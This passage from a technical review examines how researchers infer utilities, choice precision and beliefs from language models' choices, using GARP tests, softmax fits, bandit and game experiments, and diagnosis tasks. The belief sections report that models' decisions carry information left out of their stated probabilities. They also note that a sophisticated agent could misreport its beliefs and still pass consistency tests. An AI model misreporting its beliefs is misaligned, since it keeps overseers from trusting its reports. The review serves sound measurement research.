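The researchers also simulated choices from known mixtures and refitted them. With one ordering, recovery was almost perfect. With five, the correlation between true and recovered utilities was still 0.95, but the smaller components were less accurate and the fit underestimated the share of coin tosses. Recovery was worst when many orderings were similar or when coin tosses made up most of the mixture. The paper reports good recovery for up to four orderings, although its main simulations used one, two, three or five. DeepSeek-R1's count of 4.89 is close to the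 maximum of five. Recovery is weaker there, and the limit may have kept the count from being higher.

Good recovery is a best case here too, since the true process may not be a mixture. In the Thurstone example, option C has one mean and a large variance. A mixture that ranks the options A-B-C on 56% of occasions and C-A-B on the other 44% would produce almost the same choices. In DeepSeek-R1's answers, Denver ranks third of the 50 cities in two components but 41st in the largest one. The model may likewise have several orderings, or one ordering in which Denver's population is very uncertain. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish a mixture from noise that is correlated across comparisons.

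Some violations also remain where the mixture model finds only one ordering. OLMo 3 has an effective count of 1.00 on half-lives, so a mixture cannot explain its excess shortfall there, which is nearly eight percentage points and among the largest in the study.

Pairwise choices are limited evidence about mixtures of utility functions. If a model picks each of three options half the time in every pair, it may be alternating between the rankings A-B-C and C-B-A, or between A-C-B and B-C-A, or choosing at random. More answers to the same questions would not distinguish these possibilities. The mixture fit selects one by assuming a particular form for the choice probabilities and a prior over the weights.

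### Moral rankings read from token probabilities

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested mixtures without assuming softmax choice within each ordering. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, including physical care, fairness and loyalty, at six levels of severity. The six levels and two presentation orders gave 12 sets of 21 comparisons per model, or 60 sets in all. They read the choice probabilities from the first token, so the probabilities had no sampling error.

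A mixture of orderings has to satisfy the inequality

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Any ordering that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. So if a mixture of orderings gives probability 1 to choosing A over B and to choosing B over C, it must also give probability 1 to choosing A over C. Probabilities of 1, 1 and 0.5 for these three choices therefore satisfy weak transitivity but can't come from a mixture. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 can come from a mixture but violate weak transitivity.

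Weak transitivity held in 36 of the 60 sets. That is far more than expected by chance, since only 0.24% of the possible patterns of majority choices among seven options are transitive. GPT-5.2 satisfied it in 10 of its 12 sets, and in six of those it also made every choice with at least 90% probability. Only 13 of the 60 sets were compatible with any mixture of orderings.

The 47 failures count against Thurstone's model as well as the mixtures of Chawla and colleagues. Thurstone's model is also a mixture of orderings, because each draw of the noise puts the options in some order. It therefore can't reproduce these sets exactly, even with unequal variances. But the test is pass or fail, so it doesn't distinguish small failures from large ones. For example, probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.97 violate the inequality, although a single ranking describes them almost perfectly. Wasson and colleagues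 do not report how large the failures were.

Reversing the presentation order changed the ranking, or the set of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of Grok's sets, physical care fell from the most serious violation to the second least serious. Position bias can even create a ranking. If the pairs follow the order of a list, a model that always picks the first option will appear to rank the options in list order, and reversing every pair will reverse its ranking. Passing a transitivity test in one order is therefore not enough to show that one utility function fits a model's choices.

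Averaging can hide these problems. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models satisfied both weak transitivity and the mixture test, even though Gemini had failed the mixture test in each separate set. All four ranked harm to physical wellbeing as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least serious. Averaging can make incompatible choices compatible with a mixture, but not the reverse, because an average of mixtures is itself a mixture. It can either create or destroy weak transitivity. For example, if the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and A over C are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another, each set follows a ranking, but the averages (0.55, 0.75 and 0.45) form a majority cycle.

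### Choices from budgets

Economists often test for a utility function by asking people to divide a budget between goods. Suppose a shopper with $10 buys two apples and four bananas when apples cost $1 and bananas $2, but four apples and two bananas when the prices are swapped. Each time, the other basket would have cost only $8, so the first purchase suggests that the shopper prefers the first basket, and the second suggests the opposite.

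The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions. A chosen basket is revealed preferred to any other that the shopper could have afforded, and these preferences can be linked in chains. Under GARP, if a chain leads from basket x to basket y, then x must have cost at least the full budget when the shopper chose y. By Afriat's theorem, choices satisfy GARP if and only if they all maximise the same continuous, increasing and concave utility function. Many such functions usually fit the same choices.

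GARP makes no allowance for errors, so researchers also measure how badly choices violate it. To calculate the critical cost efficiency index, they reduce every budget by the same proportion when working out what the shopper could have afforded. The index is the largest fraction of the budgets that leaves no contradictions. In the example it is 0.8, because the rejected baskets cost 80% of the budget.

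*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using this index to evaluate and train language models, since the index needs no correct answers or human ratings. The paper reports no experiments. Andrews notes that the index can equal 1 even when GARP fails, if a rejected basket would have cost exactly the whole budget, but proves that random prices almost always prevent this. Andrews also stresses that a model can satisfy GARP while pursuing a harmful goal.

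Passing may mean little if the budgets rarely allow a violation. If one budget is so much larger than the other that their lines never cross, no pair of choices can violate GARP. Even in the example above, a shopper who picked a random point on each line would pass eight times out of nine. The solution is to use many budgets that cross.

*The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) shows that adding goods usually makes the GARP test weaker. In one of its examples with two budgets, 82% of possible choices satisfy GARP with two goods and about 95% with three. A violation requires the shopper to concentrate spending on goods that would be unusually cheap at another budget's prices. With many goods, most ways of dividing a budget spread the money too evenly to produce a violation. In simulations based on grocery prices, more than 95% of random choices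 from ten budgets passed once there were 11 goods. Even with 50 budgets, the pass rate reached 95% at 20 goods. Andrews suggests that GARP may be more demanding in richer settings than those tested so far, but this is probably true only if those settings add budgets rather than goods.

### GARP tests on language models

In an early test, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to divide 100 points between two goods at 25 different sets of prices. The goods were payments from two risky assets, money now and in a month, money for itself and for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. In each version, the model satisfied GARP in 81 to 95 of 100 runs, and its average efficiency index was at least 0.997, higher than that of human participants. The budgets made GARP hard to satisfy by chance, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated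 it.

The high scores depended on how the prompt presented the choice. The original prompt gave prices as the number of units one point would buy. Giving them as the number of points one unit cost lowered the average index to between 0.70 and 0.90, and asking the model to choose from 11 listed options lowered it to between 0.78 and 0.91. Human participants also became less consistent, but by less.

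The utilities fitted to GPT-3.5's choices under the original wording suggest that it may have been applying an arithmetic rule. In all four versions, the weight on the first good (the better outcome, for the risky assets) was between 0.50 and 0.51, and the curvature parameter was between 0.47 and 0.52. The human estimates varied much more across the versions. If both parameters are exactly 0.5, the best choice is to divide the points in proportion to the number of units that each point buys. A model could follow this rule without using any information about what the goods are. Its choices would satisfy GARP, and the fitted utility would describe them accurately but provide no information about the model's attitude to risk, delay, strangers or food.

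Tests on moral questions gave weaker results. In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) asked 39 models to answer five questions together, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. In each of 161 rounds, a model chose from 100 combinations of answers. A changing constraint limited these combinations, as prices limit which baskets of goods a shopper can buy. No model satisfied GARP exactly. Seven were more consistent than at least 95% of simulated random choosers facing the same options, and about two would be expected to do so by chance. Seror also fitted a utility function to each model's answers, but warns that the GARP violations limit the validity of those estimates.

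## Choice precision and what it is confused with

Two models can have the same utilities and still choose differently, because one nearly always picks the better option and the other often misses it. Precision, written β, describes this difference. It enters the softmax rule as a multiplier on utility:

P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(b))

If option A is worth 1 more than option B, the chooser picks A 50% of the time when β is 0, 73% when β is 1 and 95% when β is 3. *Utility Engineering* did not fit a separate β because it measured utilities in units of the noise.

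### Noise, slips or the cost of thinking

One explanation for imperfect precision is noise in the evaluation of each option, as in a random utility model. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution with scale s, then the precision parameter β is 1/s.

Another explanation is random error, where the chooser knows which option is better but sometimes slips. A constant slip rate makes different predictions from the softmax rule when the stakes change. Suppose an assistant picks the cheaper flight 90% of the time when it saves $50. If the assistant's utility is proportional to money, the softmax rule predicts 98.8% when the saving is $100, because the log-odds double, while a constant slip rate still predicts 90%.

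The third explanation is that finding the best option takes effort. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, measure this effort as information. The chooser starts with a default distribution q, the probabilities with which it would act without deliberating, and deliberation turns q into a new distribution p. The information cost is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q to p, which is zero if nothing changes and grows as p moves away from q. Each unit of information costs 1/β units of utility, so the chooser maximises

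Σ p(a)U(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a))

To find the best p, define a candidate

p*(a) = q(a) exp(βU(a)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives U(a) = (1/β)[ln(p*(a)/q(a)) + ln Z]. Substituting this into the objective cancels q and leaves

(1/β) ln Z − (1/β) Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/p*(a))

The first term does not depend on p. The sum in the second term is the divergence between p and p*, which is never negative and is zero only when they are equal. The best p is therefore p*, which is the ordinary softmax rule when q is uniform.

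We can check this with two options worth 1 and 0, an even default and β = 1. Choosing the better option 73% of the time gives an expected utility of 0.73 and an information penalty of 0.11, for a net 0.62. Always choosing it gives a utility of 1 but a penalty of 0.69, for a net 0.31, which is less than the 0.50 from tossing a coin.

A simple search procedure gives the same probabilities. The chooser draws options at random from q and accepts each with probability exp(β(U − U_max)), where U_max is the highest possible utility. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) simulates this kind of search over a million options, with utilities between 0 and 1 that follow a quadratic curve. Raising β from 10 to 100 increases the average number of options inspected from about 19 to about 199, but raises the average utility of the choice only from 0.89 to 0.99.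 The amount of search therefore grows roughly in proportion to precision, while the gains in utility shrink.

A good softmax fit does not show that the chooser explicitly trades expected utility against information processing. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) notes that planning that stops early looks to an outside observer as if it were explicitly optimising this tradeoff. Ortega and colleagues add that for any policy, one can construct an objective that makes it optimal. Distinguishing noise from limited search takes other evidence, such as whether precision rises when the chooser has more time. Models of deliberation time make this link explicit by treating precision as the product of the chooser's caution and the speed at which it gathers evidence.

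### Scale, habits and sampling temperature

For two options, the formula with a default distribution rearranges to

ln(P(A)/P(B)) = ln(q(A)/q(B)) + β(U(A) − U(B))

Precision and utility enter the choice model only as a product, so choices can't determine the scale of either, even when researchers know the payoffs. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026), six language models played a version of matching pennies in which every payoff was a multiple of a base prize. Raising the base prize tenfold moved no model's average choice share by more than 4.4 percentage points. If utility is measured in dollars, these nearly unchanged choices mean that precision fell to about a tenth of its earlier value, but if utility is measured in base prizes, precision stayed about the same.

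The default distribution causes a second confusion. Position bias belongs to q here, and it has the same effect on the log-odds as extra utility for whichever option comes first. Foster therefore presented each action equally often in first and second place, with different letters as labels. In one condition, Top was worth $250 on average and Bottom $150, assuming that Column chose evenly. When Gemma 4 31B answered immediately, it always chose Top when Top came first and never when it came second. Pooling the two orders gives 50%, which implies a precision of zero, although the model's choice was perfectly predictable in either order. The data don't determine its precision, since a strong enough position bias can hide any utility difference. When a larger prize raised Top's average value to $450, the model chose it 92% of the time overall, so the payoffs did affect its choices.

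When the answer is a single token, sampling temperature directly affects the fitted precision. Sampling at temperature T divides the log-odds by T, including the part due to habit. A model that picks A 73% of the time at temperature 1 picks it 88% of the time at 0.5 and 62% at 2. Its fitted precision is therefore four times as high at 0.5 as at 2, though the model itself is unchanged. If the model first reasons in writing, temperature affects every token of the reasoning, and this formula no longer describes its effect on the final choice.

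Raising the temperature does not give a model control over how random its choices are. Foster asked models to choose one letter with a stated probability and the other letter otherwise. When the probabilities were unequal, Gemma 4 chose the more likely letter in all 23,040 immediate answers, collected at several temperatures. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), models failed to sample correctly from uniform and Gaussian distributions even at a temperature of 10. In Foster's task, Gemma 4 with a random number generator and written reasoning chose the less likely letter 663 times in 3,840 decisions, against an expected 666. The tools available to an agent can change the randomness of its choices more than its sampling settings do.

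### Training with a reference model

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards good responses and penalises departures from a reference model, typically the version before this training. The optimum has the same form as the softmax rule with a default distribution. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives it, for a fixed prompt, as

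π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/c) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward for response y, and c is the strength of the penalty. The reference model π_ref replaces q, and 1/c replaces β.

A researcher who has both models' probabilities can infer differences in reward from them. Suppose the only possible responses are A and B, and the trained model gives A 80% and B 20%. If the reference model had the same probabilities, the implied rewards are equal, and A's advantage comes from earlier training. If the reference model gave each response 50%, A's implied reward is higher by c ln 4, or about 1.4c. A researcher who looked only at the trained model could not distinguish the two cases.

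Solving for r(y) leaves an unknown constant, c ln Z, which can differ between prompts. It cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) notes, but not when we compare responses to different prompts. We also can't infer c from the final model, because doubling both the rewards and the penalty gives the same optimum. We can't infer it from how far the model has moved either. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that training k times, each time with the latest model as the new reference, has the same optimum as training once with the penalty divided by k.

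These calculations also assume that training reached the optimum. The formula returns an implied reward for nearly any pair of models, however their developers produced them. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that the implied reward for its own training method changes as the model changes, so the formula does not show that training maximised a fixed reward.

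### Precision in bandit tasks

Several studies have estimated precision from bandit tasks, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. The player's values then change with experience, so the researcher needs a model of learning as well as a choice rule. The Rescorla–Wagner rule keeps a value V for each option and, after each choice, moves the chosen option's value part of the way towards the reward r:

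V ← V + α(r − V)

The learning rate α sets how far V moves toward each reward. If V starts at 0 and α is 0.2, a reward of 1 raises V to 0.2, and a reward of 0 on the next try lowers it to 0.16. The softmax rule then converts the values into choice probabilities.

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, fitted this model to DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. Each model played 200 games of 100 rounds per condition, choosing between Planet X and Planet Y with a single token. When both planets paid out 25% of the time, the models usually settled on one. At the strictest sampling settings, they chose the same planet in at least 80% of rounds in 90–97% of games. The fitted learning rates were low, between 0.09 and 0.22. The fit allowed precision to range from 0 to 5, and the group estimates were all between 4.998 and 5.

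Learning rates were highly reliable across runs, but precision had a reliability close to zero. The researchers attribute this to the ceiling, which left almost no variation between runs. They describe the high precision as genuine, though they later acknowledge that the wrong choice model could also have produced it.

At the strictest settings, DeepSeek and Gemini stayed with their choice after 97% of losses. A habit of repeating the last choice would explain this without high precision, but the softmax rule alone would require a precision of about 14. This estimate counts a payout as 1, so a planet that pays 25% of the time should usually have a value near 0.25. It also assumes that the other planet's value is still 0. With those values and a precision of 5, the softmax rule predicts that the model picks the better-looking planet 78% of the time. The first round also conflicts with the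 fitted model. Both values start at 0, so the softmax rule predicts an even split at any precision, yet the models almost always chose X.

The sampling settings add to the problem. Two of the four configurations used a top-p of 0.5, a stricter cut-off than the lottery study's, which kept 90% of the probability. If X and Y hold nearly all the probability, a top-p of 0.5 leaves only the more likely of the two. The choice is then deterministic at any temperature, so the best-fitting precision is weak evidence of the probabilities the model assigned to the planets.

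Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, included some of these missing habits. One of their tasks had four slot machines whose average payoffs drifted over 300 rounds. They compared 31 people with 11 configurations of language models, some of which reasoned before choosing. Their learning model tracks both the expected payoff of each machine and the uncertainty about it. The simplest choice rule uses only expected payoffs, while the fullest adds a bonus for uncertain machines and another for repeating the last choice. The fitted precision depended strongly on which rule they used:

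| Player | Precision, payoffs only | Precision, with both bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 0.161 | 0.168 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.142 | 0.094 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, high thinking | 0.223 | 0.109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.257 | 0.135 |

Nine of the 11 configurations were more precise than people under the simplest choice rule, but all 11 were less precise under the fullest rule. The fitted uncertainty bonus was negative for every language model, which means they avoided unfamiliar machines. The simplest rule has no term for this avoidance, so the avoidance probably inflated its estimate of how closely the models attended to payoffs. The conclusion that language models explore more randomly than people in this task therefore depends on the fullest rule being right.

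Zhang and colleagues also fitted the fullest rule to standard bandit algorithms. One of them, the upper confidence bound algorithm, adds a bonus to each machine's average payoff and picks the highest total. It makes no random choices, yet its fitted precision was 0.057, about a third of the human value. The fitted rule has the wrong form for the algorithm's bonus, and the resulting errors lower the fitted precision just as random choices would. This may also explain why changing the sampling temperature had no clear effect on the language models' fitted precision. If most of the apparent randomness comes from errors in the choice rule, adding some real randomness will change the estimate little.

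The researchers checked parameter recovery by simulating players with human-like parameters, including an average uncertainty bonus of 0.88. The simulated players' average precision was 0.168, and the fit recovered 0.171. The language models' fitted uncertainty bonuses ranged from −2.5 to −10.5, so the check does not cover them.

### Quantal response equilibrium

In a game, the value of an action depends on what the other players do. Logit quantal response equilibrium extends the softmax rule to this case by making each player's choice probabilities a softmax of expected payoffs, calculated from the other players' actual choice probabilities. Precision is usually written λ here. Players choose at random when λ is 0, and as λ grows, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone.

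Foster's game shows how this works. Suppose k is 8. In the Nash equilibrium, Row chooses Top half the time and Column chooses Left one time in eight. Now measure payoffs in base prizes and set λ to 1 for both players. If p is the probability of Top and q that of Left, the equilibrium has to satisfy

ln(p/(1 − p)) = 8q − 1 and ln(q/(1 − q)) = 1 − 2p

The solution is p = 0.84 and q = 0.33, so Row now favours Top, the action with the large prize. In an earlier experiment with these payoff ratios, 96% of human participants in Row's position also chose Top.

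The six language models chose Top in 95 to 99.7% of replies when they reasoned first. No value of λ shared by both players can produce this, because the equilibrium share of Top never exceeds about 85%. As Row chooses Top more often, Column chooses Right more often, which makes Top less valuable. But if Row expected Column to choose each option half the time, a λ of 1 would be enough to make Row choose Top 95% of the time. The estimate of precision therefore depends on what we assume the model believes about its opponent.

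Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, estimated λ for seven models and then corrected their own first results. In one game, each player sees a private number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one, and the opponent can challenge the claim. Among the five models with usable data, λ ranged from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o mini. λ has units of 1/payoff, so multiplying every payoff by ten would divide λ by ten. Pechon-Elkins and Chun therefore also multiplied λ by the average difference between the best and worst available utilities, which gave 1.77 and 3.80.

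Rescaling removes the arbitrary unit but does not correct a mistaken utility formula. The formula in this study rewards players for the number they claim, although the game does not. It also uses a fixed rule for the player's beliefs about the opponent instead of the opponent's equilibrium probabilities. For decisions about whether to bluff with a low number, the fitted softmax model gave GPT-4o mini's held-out choices a typical probability of 0.50, no better than a coin toss, while a constant bluff rate gave them 0.70. GPT-4o mini had the highest λ of the five language models, but the assumed payoffs still did not predict its bluffing.

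In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the estimated choice precision λ was 0 for every model with usable data. A λ of 0 should mean random play, yet these models cooperated in 85 to 99.5% of rounds. The assumed utilities usually favour defection, so a positive λ would have made the observed cooperation less likely, and the fit stopped at 0, the lowest value allowed. The models' choices were highly consistent, and the estimate of 0 reflects their disagreement with the assumed utilities.

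Some of the original estimates did not describe a model's choices. The researchers had limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, and Kimi K2 often used them all on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer. In the prisoner's dilemma, the software recorded each empty answer as defection. The first version of the paper reported a λ of 1.10 for Kimi K2, but 78% of the model's recorded moves were empty answers counted as defections.

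Sampling temperature remains a problem even for the valid data. All the main games used a temperature of 1, which Pechon-Elkins and Chun say mixes the models' preferences with the providers' sampling settings. They also ran Claude Haiku at four temperatures and found no clear trend in its bluff rate, but ten games at each setting were too few to rule one out. In simulations, their procedure recovered moderate values of λ well from as few as 18 games, so more games of the same kind would not have fixed the main problems.

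### Comparing precision across models

A study that compares precision across models should state its utility scale and use it for every model. It can also report how often each model is predicted to choose the better option at a given payoff difference, since this percentage does not depend on the unit of utility. The study should vary the order and labels of the options and fit a separate term for any habit of favoring a position or label, instead of pooling the answers.

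Researchers should also report the temperature, top-p and top-k settings, the token limit, the available tools and whether the model reasoned first. They can't always match these conditions across models. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) repeated a counting test on ten models, nine of which offered no temperature control. A precision estimate for a model without that control describes the model together with its provider's settings. Researchers should put empty and invalid answers in a separate category so that the fit does not treat them as choices.

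The fitted model should also predict held-out choices better than simple alternatives, such as a constant choice rate or a tendency to repeat the last choice. In tasks with several steps, researchers may need to estimate planning limits together with precision, because an agent that looks only one step ahead can make the same mistakes as an imprecise one. Parameter recovery tests should cover the range of values that the fit returns. If an estimate reaches the edge of its permitted range, the study should report it as a bound. The bandit fits of Wang, Ward and Zhang, for instance, show at most that precision was 5 or higher under their choice model, which is not enough to rank the three models.

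## Separating beliefs from utilities

Choices under uncertainty depend on beliefs as well as utilities, so a researcher who is wrong about an agent's beliefs will usually misjudge its utilities too. Suppose a model decides whether patients have an illness, and it believes that a particular patient is ill with probability p. Diagnosing the illness risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p)c_FP. Ruling it out risks a missed case, with an expected cost of p × c_FN. The model should diagnose the illness once p passes the threshold t at which these costs are equal, which gives

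c_FN / c_FP = (1 − t)/t

Suppose the model diagnoses every patient whose true probability of illness is above 0.2, and no others. If its beliefs are accurate, it treats a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm. But if it believes that patients at this threshold have a one-in-three chance of being ill, it treats a missed case as only twice as bad.

A model that always doubles the odds of illness and has a cost ratio of 2 makes the same diagnosis for every patient as an accurate model with a cost ratio of 4. Both are at the borderline when the true odds are 1 to 4, which the first model judges to be 1 to 2. Observing more patients would not tell the two models apart, so researchers have to measure the beliefs separately, or set the probabilities or the costs themselves.

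### Eliciting beliefs and decisions separately

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured beliefs separately from decisions in four diagnosis tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in young children. The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In one conversation, the model reported the probability that a patient had the condition. In another, given the same evidence, it said whether it could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. The researchers recorded these two answers as a diagnosis of illness, a diagnosis of no illness, or a deferral.

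They then fitted three costs, for a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral, using the softmax rule to convert expected costs into choice probabilities. Only the ratios between the costs are meaningful. If the costs are 1, 4 and 0.5, for example, an agent that always chooses the option with the lowest expected cost rules out the illness when its probability is below 12.5%, diagnoses it above 50%, and defers in between.

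The researchers checked how well the fitted costs described each model by counting how often the model chose the action with the lowest expected cost, given its reported probability. They also asked the models to state their own cost ratios and scored these the same way. In another condition, they put the model's reported probability into the decision prompt and refitted the costs.

| Model | Self-reported costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, own probability in the prompt |
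|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The fitted costs matched more decisions than the self-reported costs for every model. The self-reports often exaggerated how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. Asking about a specific patient raised the share of decisions that Llama's self-reported costs matched to 60.4%, almost as high as the share for its fitted costs, but lowered DeepSeek's share to 32.4%.

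This comparison favours the fitted costs because they were fitted to the same decisions. The score also isn't adjusted for models that almost always make the same decision. Some models deferred in nearly every case, and a deferral cost close to zero reproduces that behaviour whatever the model believes. On diabetes, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched its fitted costs in 98.6% of cases and its self-reported costs in none. This high score may reflect a nearly constant answer more than a consistent trade-off between errors.

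Random errors in the reported probabilities had little effect on the fitted ratios. Adding noise that changed the probabilities by about 10% on average moved the median ratios by at most 2.5%, and averaging five reports per patient moved them by less than 2%. Systematic errors are more serious because averaging would not remove them. If a model acted on twice the odds it reported, the fitted ratio of missed-case to false-alarm disutility would be twice the true one.

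### Changing the costs or the probabilities

If a model combines separate beliefs and costs, a prompt should be able to change one without changing the other. Yamin and colleagues tested this with prompts that stated the cost of each error and prompts that stated the patient's true probability of illness. They predicted how much each prompt would reduce losses by simulating an agent with the model's original beliefs and fitted costs, replacing only the part that the prompt addressed. They then compared the predicted reduction with the actual one.

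For cost prompts, the predicted and actual gains correlated at 0.56. The fitted cost ratios usually moved towards the stated ones, but moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. For probability prompts, the correlation was −0.26, so larger predicted gains tended to go with slightly smaller actual ones.

The correlations rose to 0.91 and 0.75 when the researchers refitted the costs to the decisions that followed each prompt. This shows that beliefs and costs can still describe the new decisions once the costs are allowed to change. It does not show that they can predict those decisions in advance, because the refitted costs come from the same decisions whose benefits they are meant to predict.

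The result for probability prompts makes it hard to separate beliefs cleanly from preferences. A patient's probability of illness gives no information about how bad a missed diagnosis would be, so stating it should not affect the fitted costs. Yet when the prompt stated it, the models acted as if deferring had become more costly. Even stating the model's own reported probability changed the fitted costs substantially, although a model already acting on that probability would have learned nothing from it. GPT-5's 100% score therefore shows that it can apply a consistent rule to a probability in the prompt, but not that it was following the same rule before the probability was stated.

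One explanation is that the models' preferences actually depend on whether the prompt mentions a probability. Another is that the original decisions didn't come from weighing probabilities and utilities. The prompt includes the question "Can you make a decision", which a model could interpret as asking whether it has enough information. Stating a probability would then make it more likely to answer yes, and this change could only appear in the fit as a lower utility for deferring.

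This also affects the use of lotteries with stated probabilities to measure utilities. Helzner combines such lotteries with other choices in a choice model that assumes the same utilities and precision govern both. If stating a probability changes how a language model weighs outcomes, utilities measured from the lotteries may not apply to its other decisions.

### Is the reported belief the one in use?

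A model's reported probability may have little connection to its decisions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) derived two conditions that a reported belief must meet if the model is acting on it. They assume that the model approximately maximises expected utility, in a broad sense that covers the softmax rule and all other random utility models. They don't need to know the utilities, as long as these depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill.

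One condition is sufficiency, which means that given the reported belief, the decision should not help to predict the truth. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of illness for each of 100 patients, then diagnoses illness in half of them. If 20 of the 50 diagnosed patients turn out to be ill, but only 10 of the other 50, the model used information in its decisions that it left out of its reports.

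The other condition is monotonicity. As the reported probability of illness rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that are relatively better if the patient is ill. With only two possible diagnoses, this means that a higher reported probability never makes the model less likely to diagnose illness.

Yamin and colleagues prove that if both of these conditions hold, some approximately rational agent with exactly the reported beliefs would produce the same combination of reports, decisions and outcomes. No other test of these data could therefore rule out the reported beliefs without further assumptions about the utilities. But passing is weak evidence of honesty, and the researchers note that a sophisticated agent could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

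A model that always reports half the odds it acts on would meet both conditions, because its reports still contain all the information in its beliefs and rise and fall with them. But a researcher who trusted those reports would infer a cost ratio of 4 if the true ratio were 2.

The researchers applied both tests to the same four models and four diagnosis tasks. Sufficiency failed in all 16 combinations. They measured the size of each failure by how much adding the model's decision to its reported probability improved predictions of illness. On average, adding the decision reduced squared error by 15% for Llama and by 5 to 6% for the other three models. Some individual reductions were larger, including 22% for DeepSeek on heart disease. Nine combinations clearly satisfied monotonicity, six were consistent with a weaker version, and only Llama on fever violated it. The reported probabilities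 therefore contain much of the information behind these decisions, but a cost fit that relies on them will treat the rest as noise.

### Equivalent instructions and implied thresholds

Researchers can detect the distortion if they specify the utilities instead of inferring them. Smolin and Wilder (2026) did this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, as part of a broader test of whether one belief can explain many different answers. They used 500 cases in each of three tasks: deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, a language model gave 16 answers, including a numerical probability and 13 yes-or-no decisions.

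Their statistical model gives each case a single hidden number z between 0 and 1, which represents the language model's degree of belief. The probability of a yes is

ln(P(yes)/P(no)) = a + b ln(z/(1 − z))

where a and b are fitted for each question. The implied threshold is the value of z at which yes and no are equally likely. If a is 2.77 and b is 2, for example, ln(z/(1 − z)) has to be about −1.39, which gives a threshold of 0.2. The numerical probability sets the scale of z, because the statistical model assumes that it equals z on average.

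For the most capable models, beliefs inferred from some of the answers predicted the others well. The predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly (a measure called concordance), compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, the numerical probability alone gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were much less predictable.

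Twelve of the decisions came with an explicit rule, which the researchers stated in three equivalent ways. A model might be told to act if the probability is above 20%, to treat a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm, or to consider a bet that wins 4 points if the event occurs and loses 1 otherwise. An agent that maximises expected points or minimises expected loss should use a threshold of 20% in all three versions. The researchers did the same for thresholds of one third, 10% and 5%.

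Of the three models whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder plotted, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed values, and its thresholds differed little between versions. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B deviated more, and their thresholds depended on the wording. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to act under an equivalent rule, which they note risk aversion could explain. The fit uses the same hidden belief for all three versions, so it attributes the differences to how the model turns that belief into a decision.

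These thresholds also help check whether a model's reports are distorted. Suppose a model reports half the odds it acts on and correctly follows an instruction to act above 20%. It would start acting when its reported probability was about 11%. The closer a model's implied thresholds are to the instructed ones, the less likely such a distortion is, unless the model also misapplies the instructions in a way that cancels it. When the thresholds are far from the instructed values, as in the weaker models, we can't tell whether the reports or the decision rule is wrong.

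Models that reason in writing raise a further difficulty, because their beliefs can change as they reason. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several pieces of reasoning about the same case, then sampled several probability reports after each. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the reports for a case. A probability from a separate conversation may therefore differ from the belief behind a decision, even if it accurately reflects what the model believed in that conversation. Researchers can reduce this mismatch by asking for the probability and the decision in separate continuations of the same reasoning. This improved the predictions in most of Smolin and Wilder's comparisons.

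### Level-k beliefs about other players

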